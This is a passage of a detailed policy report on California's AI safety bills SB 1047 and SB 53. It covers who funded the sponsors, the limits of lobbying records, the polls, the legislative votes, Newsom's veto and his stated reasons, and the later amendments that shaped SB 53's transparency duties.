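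The Survival and Flourishing Fund's similar list from a year earlier, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, suggested up to $290,000 more for the Action Fund and up to $640,000 more for the Center for AI Safety. By 2025, the figure for the Action Fund, an advocacy organisation, was nearly three times that for the Center, a charity. The evaluators may have come to see lobbying as the better use of an extra dollar, but the figures also depend on what each organisation asked for and had already received.

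### Lobbying reports and the missing link to a bill

The next table separates the grants from lobbying and from money that the records connect to one of the bills.

| Kind of money | Payer and date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| General grant | Open Philanthropy, November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 |
| Grant for a fellowship, workshop and prizes | Open Philanthropy, February 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1,433,000 |
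| General grant | Open Philanthropy, April 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $4,025,729 |
| General grant (exit) | Open Philanthropy, October 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1,866,559 |
| Grant | Tallinn, probably 2024 | Center for AI Safety | $1.1 million |
| Grant | Tallinn, probably 2024 | Action Fund | $1.6 million |
| General grant | Tallinn, 2025 | Center for AI Safety | $289,000 |
| General grant | Tallinn, 2025 | Action Fund | $772,000 |
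| State lobbying | Each sponsor that employs lobbyists, quarterly | Lobbyists and related costs | One total for all bills |
| Money traceable to SB 1047 or SB 53 | – | – | None of the grants above names either bill |

The grants total about $16.2 million, but only about $2.4 million, or 15%, went to the Action Fund, which sponsored SB 1047. At least $772,000 of that $2.4 million came after the veto. The $16.2 million is therefore a badly wrong figure for the cost of the campaign. It also excludes whatever Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action spent, since none of these grants went to them.

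Lobbying reports cannot supply the missing funding information. California Target Book, a political reference service, matches bills with the lobbying reports that mention them, but the reports rarely concern one bill alone. Amazon's report for the last quarter of 2024, for instance, listed SB 1047 with five other bills and alcohol policy. The quarter began two days after Newsom vetoed the bill, so a mention does not show that much lobbying on it took place that quarter.

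Lobbyists identify bills in their reports only by number, and the legislature reuses the numbers every session. California Target Book warns that a search may turn up reports about an older bill, because organisations keep lobbying over how the state carries out a law after it passes. The previous session's SB 53 was a law on storing firearms, so a researcher who added up every 2025 report mentioning "SB 53" could include gun groups that had no interest in AI.

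Adding up different organisations' totals can also count the same money twice. When a company pays a trade association that lobbies, both may report the money, according to a CalMatters article on its lobbying data that LAist republished. CalMatters also used the data to estimate how often organisations got their way. It counted support for a bill as successful if the legislature passed the bill, even if the governor then vetoed it, so SB 1047 counts as a success for its sponsors.

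### What the campaign did with its resources

Most of the visible work required staff time more than large purchases. The sponsors had lawyers and political staff who could propose wording, respond to amendments and speak to the press. Calvin had a legal and policy role at the Action Fund, and Sunny Gandhi ran political affairs at Encode Justice. Salaries like theirs are a normal use of general support grants, so a grant can help pass a bill without mentioning it.

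The sponsors also assembled a coalition. In April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee described SB 1047's supporters as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations". In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a variety of advocacy groups. For SB 53, the same committee listed civil society, labour and AI safety groups as supporters, along with one large developer, Anthropic. Organised labour supported both bills, although neither was mainly about jobs.

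Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047, according to Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill and is quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Ball complained that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they backed the bill because they disliked AI in general. Astral Codex Ten partly agrees. It reads the union's letter to Newsom as mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their work, but says a later open letter gave more attention to the risks the bill addressed.

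Broad coalitions usually work this way, and a union can want more control over AI companies without having a theory of AI catastrophe. But Ball had identified a real drawback. If allies join for reasons that have little to do with a bill's provisions, their support is weaker evidence that those provisions are sound, and the sponsors may later have to campaign for their allies' priorities too.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed SB 1047, and Bengio wrote an article for *Fortune* supporting it. Donors could pay for staff to contact such researchers and publicise their views, but an endorsement alone is not evidence that money changed anyone's mind.

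### The polls

Both sides used polls to claim that the public agreed with them. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047 and that technology workers favoured it even more than the general public did. It gave no percentages for either claim. Its only figures came from a survey of AI researchers, in which 70% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority and 73% had substantial or extreme concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey shows that many experts were worried, but not that they wanted this bill, since someone could share the concern and still oppose state regulation or prefer a federal law.

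The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, released a rival poll with a question that the bill's supporters considered loaded. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, parodied the question as asking people whether they supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. The Chamber did not use that wording, but the parody shows that the two sides disagreed over whether the question should describe the dangers the bill addressed or the costs of regulation.

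According to the same account, people from both sides then agreed on a neutral description, and a poll using it found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. Support was strong among Democrats and Republicans, young and old, and technology workers.

This result is better evidence than a poll that one side worded alone, because opponents had a chance to remove phrases that would have favoured the bill. But few Californians could have had a settled opinion on a technical bill that kept changing, so most respondents were reacting to a description they had just read. A question about testing powerful models for their ability to help build weapons would probably attract more support than one about fines, even though SB 1047 contained both. The 62% suggests that voters would accept a law like this when somebody explained it evenly. It is little evidence of how many of them would have noticed a veto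 or held it against Newsom.

Olle cited public opinion as a reason the veto was wrong. She said the vast majority of Californians wanted their leaders to prioritise AI safety and did not trust companies to do so on their own. The polls reasonably support her statement about safety as a goal, but they cannot show which duties a safety law should impose.

### The charge that a few donors were behind the bill

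Critics argued that SB 1047 was the project of a small, wealthy network. The newsletter From the New World wrote that the Center for AI Safety had written and co-sponsored the bill, which the newsletter author's own organisation, Alliance for the Future, opposed. It linked the center to three donors from the effective altruism movement: Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It also quoted the journalist Tim Lee's report that Hendrycks put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%. The newsletter implied that a few people with unusual beliefs had used their money to influence California law.

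The grant records confirm the links to Moskovitz and Tallinn. They show that the Center for AI Safety depended heavily on two donors, and that Tallinn's support became more important as Open Philanthropy withdrew. The link to Bankman-Fried is much less relevant. FTX collapsed in November 2022, fifteen months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so he could not have financed the campaign, whatever he had given the center earlier.

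The picture of a network is also partly true, since people in this field often fund, evaluate and recommend one another's work. Two of the nine evaluators the Survival and Flourishing Fund named in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the fund also recommended to other donors that year. The forum post that reported Tallinn's grants also encouraged readers to give more to the same organisations. But the fund's panel had separate tracks for evaluators concerned with fairness and with freedom, so its members did not all start from the same view of AI.

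The evidence does not fully support the claim about authorship. Sponsors in California ordinarily help draft bills, and nobody hid who the sponsors were. Economic Security California Action came from outside the AI safety movement and brought its own proposal. Astral Codex Ten joked that the group was not part of "our conspiracy". The legislature and industry also changed so much of the text that the enrolled bill was not simply what the Center for AI Safety had asked for.

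Olle answered that the opponents' money was more powerful. In her statement after the veto, she blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry" that wanted to keep regulation to a minimum. Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that the opponents had spent decades building political connections, while the AI safety movement had barely existed that long. On this view, the donors' grants let a new movement compete but did not give it an advantage.

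The financial comparison is less one-sided than Olle suggested. LAist reported that Google spent an average of about $261,000 a quarter on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, before the summer surge over journalism. Tallinn's $1.6 million grant to the Action Fund was about six times that quarterly average. But the grant had to support an entire organisation, including its work in Washington, whereas Google's figure covered only state lobbying, and Google also had support from trade associations. Money was not the only resource that mattered, since a long relationship with a governor can be more useful than another lobbyist.

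OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which does not fit well with a related accusation that the largest AI companies secretly wanted the bill because smaller competitors would struggle to comply with it. Critics sometimes made both this accusation and the one about the donors, but the two are different. The donors could have been sincere about the risks and still have supported a law that burdened some companies more than others.

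## The opposition, the votes and the veto

SB 1047 won every vote in the legislature, in six committees and on both floors, despite opposition from the largest AI companies. It reached Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024, and he vetoed it 20 days later, a day before his deadline.

### The votes

The tallies below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the legislature's log of the bill. The California State Assembly's official record, the *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), confirms the Assembly floor vote.

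| Date in 2024 | Stage | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
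| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, accepting the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave a different Assembly vote, 41–9. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so Engadget may have used a count taken before the remaining members voted.

In May, only one senator voted against the bill and seven were absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Three months later, nine voted against it, even though Wiener had softened it to meet industry's objections. The most likely reason for the increase is that the campaign against the bill had barely begun in May.

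In the Assembly, 13 of the 77 members present avoided taking a side on SB 1047 by not voting, although all 77 voted for the bills immediately before and after it. A bill needs 41 votes in favour however few members take part, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, but it doesn't put a "no" on the member's record. Seven of the 13 were Democrats. Another seven Democrats voted against the bill, including Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley.

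Democrats held 62 Assembly seats, enough to reach the two-thirds needed to override the veto without Republican votes, but only 46 of them had voted for the bill. Neither house attempted an override.

The margins are also weak evidence of how strongly legislators felt. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, Politico's reconstruction of the campaign, reposted by meetrajeshwar (2024), reports that the bill's critics put more of their hopes in Newsom with each vote. *Politico* (2024), a notice from the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit quoted in the article, names the reporters as Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte. They called the veto one of Newsom's least surprising decisions of the year. If legislators also expected a veto, some could have voted yes to please the bill's supporters and left Newsom to block it.

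### The large developers

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it might hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In an August letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would slow progress and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). OpenAI also argued that regulation should come from the federal government, because companies would otherwise face a confusing patchwork of state laws, according to Fortune (2024).

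Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices, so a developer could not escape it by moving. This answers the point about existing companies fairly well, but it is less convincing for founders who have yet to choose a location and might avoid a state with a reputation for strict rules. The argument for federal regulation was more obviously weak, because Congress had not passed a comparable law and showed little sign of doing so.

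The companies had less reason to object to safety testing as such. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article supporting the bill, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised the White House and other governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. SB 1047 would have made that promise enforceable. Wiener said in a statement quoted by Roll Call (2024) that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, argued that the industry particularly wanted to avoid liability for harm. That would explain why companies fought a bill requiring tests they already said they were running. But a company can sincerely favour testing and still doubt that a jury would judge its tests fairly after a disaster.

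Meta had a further reason for concern because it published the weights of its Llama models, and SB 1047 could have left it responsible for copies that others had modified.

These companies worked mainly through lobbyists, letters and their trade associations. OpenAI and the startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists on the bill.

### Investors, founders and business groups

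Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, led the campaign against SB 1047, according to Transformer. The bill would have directly regulated hardly any of the startups such firms invest in, because few would have spent $100 million on training a model. But many of these startups build products on open-weight models released by larger companies, and they would have lost a cheap source of technology if the bill had made those companies stop publishing weights. Their investors could reasonably oppose the bill for that reason.

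Some of the campaign's claims were wrong. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, claimed in a letter it circulated for founders to sign that developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". The bill at that time contained a perjury clause, but an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been perjury. Wiener removed the clause in August, but by then the claim about jail had been circulating for weeks among people who were unlikely to read the amendments.

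Founders questioned Wiener at length at an event Y Combinator hosted in July, and Politico reported that criticism from technology workers "exploded on social media". Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ron Conway were among the bill's prominent opponents. Conway had long experience of San Francisco politics and had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Opponents also hired well-known lobbying firms, some of whose leaders had ties to the governor.

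Business associations broadened the opposition beyond the AI industry. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, led a coalition that objected to the text mostly over vagueness and liability. The Bay Area Council, which represents employers including large technology companies, made a broader economic argument. Its head, Jim Wunderman, said that Newsom was trying to push AI forward in California and that the bill "would have put the brakes on it". Such associations deal with a governor on housing, taxes and many other subjects, so they can expect a hearing whatever their position on AI.

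### Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng

Two well-known computer scientists gave the opposition technical authority. One of them, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made a surprise appearance at the Y Combinator event to attack the bill. He had argued publicly that the law should regulate harmful applications of AI, not the underlying technology. On this view, a model is like an electric motor, which can power a blender or a weapon, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Supporters of SB 1047 answered that a model able to help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone builds an application with it.

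Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor sometimes called the "godmother of AI", warned that one of the bill's provisions would "devastate the open-source community". Transformer called this false because the bill explicitly exempted open-source technology from that provision. Li's broader worry still had some basis, because others could cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model.

Li's access to Newsom set her apart from most critics. She had interviewed him on stage earlier that year, and when he vetoed the bill he named her as one of the academics who would lead a new expert group on AI rules. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said it was "ironic" to give that job to outspoken opponents. Other supporters noted that Li had her own AI startup. Li replied that if ties to startups and academia were a conflict of interest, then the large companies that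 had always had the most influence were conflicted too.

### Members of Congress

Several of California's Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which was unusual for a state measure. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom and to the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas. Before a key vote, she also urged other legislators to reject the bill. Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who represented parts of Silicon Valley, opposed it too, as did San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "ill informed".

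Much of their case repeated the industry's argument that the bill could weaken California's lead in AI. Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and others also objected that the bill would make companies follow guidance that did not yet exist. Transformer replied that the guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. The members' objection fitted the March text much better than the final text.

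Lofgren's appeal to Speaker Rivas failed, and he voted for the bill. She may have persuaded some of the 14 Democrats who voted no or did not vote, but the roll call does not record their reasons. The members of Congress probably influenced Newsom more than they influenced the legislature. A Democratic governor who vetoes a safety bill from his own party can expect criticism from the left, and Pelosi's opposition made it easier for Newsom to present the veto as a position responsible Democrats could share.

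### What the opponents spent

Lobbying records do not clearly show the size of the opposition. Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying from January to June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Google spent roughly $520,000 of that total, which covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Even if both companies had spent half their budgets on SB 1047, which is very unlikely, the combined amount would have been under $400,000.

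Google's record $10.7 million for the summer quarter is no better guide, because most of it paid for the campaign against the journalism bills. Google had far more money directly at stake in that dispute than in SB 1047, which would have made it pay only if something went wrong or it broke the rules. The journalism dispute ended with an agreement for the company and the state to spend $250 million over five years on journalism and AI research, a fraction of what the original bill might have cost.

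The remaining $1 million or so was still nearly four times Google's usual quarterly spending. SB 1047 may explain part of the increase, but the legislature also decides on most other bills in the summer.

Some of the opposition's most useful activity, such as a letter from a member of Congress or a conversation between Newsom and a professor he knew, cost almost nothing and would not have appeared in these reports.

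### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, eventually took a different position from the other large AI companies. In July 2024 it told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it. It mainly asked the state to focus on companies that had caused harm and do less to police their precautions beforehand. Wiener's August amendments moved in that direction, and *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) credited the company with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he said he was not certain.

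Axios described this as cautious support, and it was not an endorsement. But it undermined the claim that no company could build frontier models under such a law, because one of the few companies building them had come to think the law was probably worthwhile.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that Wiener's amendments had "watered down" SB 1047 and left its value mainly symbolic. The amendments also failed to win over Google, Meta or OpenAI. This suggests that those companies objected more to binding state rules on their models, or to liability for them, than to the particular provisions Wiener had removed.

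### Support in the final weeks

Once the bill was on Newsom's desk, its supporters tried to show that its backing extended well beyond its sponsors. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had already endorsed it. Employees of leading AI companies told Newsom in a letter that the bill's requirements were "feasible and appropriate", in some cases contradicting their own employers. Signing the letter carried some professional risk.

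Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill even though he had called Wiener an "utter scumbag". According to the supporters' account in Astral Codex Ten, his endorsement was very valuable because nobody could easily dismiss him as a Democrat who wanted to hold back progress. It was less useful for persuading Newsom, because Musk had moved to the political right, threatened to take his companies out of California, and quarrelled with Newsom that summer over a doctored video of Kamala Harris.

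The actors' union SAG-AFTRA campaigned for the bill, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures signed a letter to Newsom, among them the producer Shonda Rhimes, the director J.J. Abrams and the actor Mark Hamill. They attracted attention that AI researchers could not. But the same month, Newsom signed legislation giving performers more control over digital copies of themselves, which was much closer to what most of them wanted from AI policy. That may have made it easier for him to disappoint them on SB 1047.

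In mid-September, Newsom said he had listened backstage at a technology conference while two leaders in the field debated whether he should sign. He told an interviewer there that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that the outcome could depend on who had called him last and how persuasive they were. He also worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on the industry. His remarks encouraged both sides to keep calling, though they may have made him sound more undecided than he was.

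### Newsom's stated reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to regulate. The bill relied on the cost and amount of computing used in training, but he thought the law should consider a system's actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or even more dangerous.

Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some dangerous systems, such as small models built for drug design. But the threshold only decided which models developers had to test. Covering small models too would have regulated many of the startups and university researchers that the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect. Transformer pointed out that a broader bill would have had even less chance of passing. The objection looks even weaker in hindsight because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold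 of 10^26 operations.

Newsom also feared that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". It might, but he offered no evidence that it would, and the same objection could be made to any safety law that leaves something out. For example, inspecting passenger aircraft could lead people to assume that hang-gliders are safe too, but few would call the inspections harmful for that reason.

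Newsom also objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A rule based on those factors would treat a model that helped to approve mortgages more strictly than one that wrote poems. That makes sense for harms like discrimination or a wrong diagnosis, where the danger comes from the setting, but it works badly for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Someone could use a general chatbot to plan a biological attack from home, with no critical decision or sensitive data involved. Newsom was describing a different kind of law from SB 1047, one closer to Ng's preference for regulating applications.

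He added that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The bill set standards for the model as a whole, so a company that had written a safety protocol for its model would not have needed another to use it for summarising emails. But the criticism has some force, because a company whose expensive model turned out to be harmless would still have had to pay for tests, yearly audits and strong security.

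Newsom also wrote that regulation must keep pace with the technology and rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems have developed and where their abilities are heading. The bill partly allowed for change through yearly updates to its compute threshold, but no state study had established that 10^26 operations was the right place to start. This was his fairest criticism, though it fit poorly with his statement that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The evidence he wanted might take years to gather, and some of the most convincing evidence would come from a disaster.

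The newsletter thezvi, which supported the bill, answered Newsom's veto message line by line. It argued that the "safeguards and policies" he described mostly meant having a safety policy, telling people what it was and following it. This understates the bill, which would also have banned some releases and exposed developers to large damages. Industry cared most about those two provisions, and Newsom discussed neither.

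Newsom's veto message omitted several of the opposition's main arguments. He did not claim that developers would leave California or that the bill would destroy open-source AI, and he called for severe and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He also disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in AI risks to national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He therefore rejected OpenAI's case for leaving the matter to the federal government, although OpenAI had wanted the veto.

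### Other explanations for the veto

The simplest explanation is that Newsom disagreed with the bill, and his record partly supports this. He wrote a book in 2013 about bringing technology into government, and he liked to recall being irritated by a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. He had twice vetoed bills requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. At the September conference he said of the AI industry, "I want to maintain our dominance." Someone with these views might well have vetoed SB 1047 without any pressure. But his stated reasons did not fit the bill well, which suggests that his veto message did not give his whole reasoning.

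The state's finances gave Newsom a more practical reason, independent of donors, to avoid upsetting the industry. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and that revenue rises and falls sharply with the fortunes of technology companies. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that this was one reason Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition. In another 2024 veto message, on a bill about zero-emission vehicles, he cited a $44.9 billion budget shortfall. He did not mention the budget in his SB 1047 message, but he opened it by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

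Critics put more weight on Newsom's personal and financial ties. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed him at the September conference and is godfather to the governor's oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to fight the campaign to recall Newsom. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, and that Conway, who had stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill.

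These ties show that opponents had easy access to Newsom, but not that it changed his decision. The recall election was in 2021, long before SB 1047 existed, and most of the donors the *Los Angeles Times* named do not appear in accounts of the fight over the bill. Newsom had also signed laws that much of the industry disliked, including one in 2024 restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children. That law is only a rough comparison, since protecting children online is popular and does not threaten the development of AI. The evidence is consistent with donors and lobbyists reinforcing a view Newsom already held. Showing that they changed his view would require a record of what he intended before they contacted him.

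National ambition is the hardest of these explanations to test, because it could have given Newsom a reason either to veto the bill or to sign it. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone planning to run for president within eight years. But a YouGov poll that month found nearly 80% of voters nationally in favour of the bill, according to Fortune, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that Californian policy has often influenced the rest of the country. Signing would have let Newsom claim credit for setting a national standard.

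Newsom's later behaviour shows how easily the theory that ambition drove the veto can fit opposite decisions. In September 2026, *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, described him as a presumptive presidential candidate who was "getting louder on AI" and had just issued an executive order on it. The article presented this as part of a wider move among Democratic hopefuls to respond to public alarm. After that year's midterm elections, he said he would welcome technology executives back to the Democratic side, but also that the law should hold AI companies liable for harm, according to Common Dreams' *'Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!'*. "I had more liability running a wine store," he said. If ambition led him both to veto a liability bill in 2024 and to call for more liability two years later, then the politics of AI had changed in between, and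 nobody could have predicted his 2024 decision from ambition alone.

Among the Democrats in Washington who opposed the bill, Pelosi may have had a more specific motive. Wiener hoped to win her seat in Congress, and many people saw her opposition as an attempt to weaken him before a possible contest with her daughter. She was close to Newsom and publicly praised him less than an hour after the veto. The rivalry was plausible, since Wiener won the seat in 2026, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported. But Pelosi may also have sincerely thought the bill was bad for her city's most important industry. Newsom showed no lasting wish to deny Wiener a success, since he signed SB 53 the following year. He had also rejected the argument that AI safety should wait for Congress.

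On this evidence, Newsom probably vetoed SB 1047 mainly because he was reluctant to burden an industry on which the state's economy and budget depended. His friends and donors in that industry shared the reluctance, and Pelosi's opposition made a veto politically safer. The bill's supporters had good arguments and favourable polls, but they could not penalise him for a veto as much as its opponents could for signing. After the veto, Wiener said in a statement on the California State Senate website that the debate had forced major AI companies to be specific about their protections, and that he would work with the governor's new expert group the following year.

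## How SB 53 was negotiated and what it requires

SB 53 began in January 2025 as one sentence stating its intent, and Wiener wrote the rest in stages over the next eight months. In July, after Newsom's expert group had reported, he added duties for AI developers. In September, a week before the final votes, he removed or weakened many of them, and what remained is now law.

### The bill before the transparency duties

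By April, after two rounds of amendments, the bill did only two things, according to the California Legislature's analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee. It created a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and it protected employees of AI developers who warned about "critical risks". Both ideas came from SB 1047, and neither had been central to the fight over that bill. The cluster also required no immediate spending, because the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) made that part of the bill depend on the legislature later funding it. The signed law has the same condition.

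According to LegiScan, the judiciary committee recommended SB 53 for the consent calendar, a list of bills that legislators expect to pass without debate. When the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers* (Miller, 2025) described it as a measure on whistleblowers and on resources for researchers and startups. The May vote is therefore not evidence that senators agreed on making companies publish safety plans. They first voted on that requirement in September, when eight opposed it.

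### The Working Group and its report

Fei-Fei Li led Newsom's Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Newsom asked them for the "trajectory analysis" of AI models that he had found missing from SB 1047, and for workable rules based on that analysis.

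The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June. It did not endorse a particular bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The group wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft. Some of that evidence came from AI companies. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

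Staff of the Assembly privacy committee quoted the report at length in their July analysis of SB 53. The report recommended that developers disclose the risks of their models, what they were doing about them, and how they justified their decisions. It compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. It also recommended that developers report harmful incidents to the government and that users be able to report them too, much as regulators collect reports of medical complications and equipment failures.

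The group noted that most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports.

The group thought disclosure alone was not enough, because a company can disclose only what it knows, and it called assessment by independent third parties "essential". Thousands of outsiders could look for problems that a company's own staff had missed, and they would have no commercial reason to play down what they found. Commenters on the March draft had replied that AI evaluation was immature, with few agreed standards and limited access to the models.

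The group's advice on which companies to regulate was awkward for Wiener. It accepted training compute as an easy first filter but warned against thresholds based on developer size. A small company could build a powerful and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, while a revenue test could cover a large firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The group also wanted the state to be able to change its thresholds quickly and replace compute with another measure if necessary.

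Both sides cited the report, the Secure AI Project to support mandatory disclosure and CalChamber to argue against Wiener's thresholds.

### July: the duties enter the bill

In the spring of 2025 it was uncertain whether Congress would let California enforce such a law. In May the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The US Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, and a week later Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53. The Working Group's report, published three weeks before Wiener's amendment, is enough to explain the timing, but a large new state law would have been much less attractive to pursue if the moratorium had survived. The signed law acknowledges that federal law could still override it.

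The 8 July text required a developer that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety and security protocol, a term from SB 1047. The developer had to describe "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risks and reduced them. It also had to publish its risk assessments, including those on models it used only internally, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The amount of the fines was still blank.

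The Assembly privacy committee strengthened the bill on 16 July, with Wiener's agreement, and approved it 10–0. It lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that defined a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. Developers would have to state the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the bill did not require them to have that ability.

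The committee's largest addition was a yearly independent audit. The staff compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams, and argued that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without oversight. The audits would begin only in 2030, to answer the objection that there were too few competent auditors. An auditor would check whether the company had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance, but not whether the company's models were safe.

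In July, the committee helped smaller companies by limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for a transparency law.

### The September amendments

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. The privacy committee's staff wrote in their analysis for the 11 September hearing that these changes narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

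| Subject | After the July committee hearing | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, including some below 10^26 operations | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Changes to the definitions | The Attorney General, by regulation | The Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides |
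| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Contractors who report risks | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million per violation |

The higher revenue threshold in the September version exempted developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the main duties. But that version also gave every developer of a frontier model some lighter duties, whatever its revenue. The July version had left out developers below $100 million altogether.

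Wiener also cut the maximum penalty for the worst repeat offenders from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for minor violations. Under the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a serious danger and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried a maximum of $1 million, which did not change. An unknowing and harmless violation, such as publishing a report late, carried at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it without paying anything. The signed law has no such grace period and sets a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. CalChamber and two technology trade groups promptly complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

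Some less noticed changes were to definitions. The July version of the bill counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The signed law counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human hacker bring down a power grid falls outside that part of the definition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave the hacker precise instructions.

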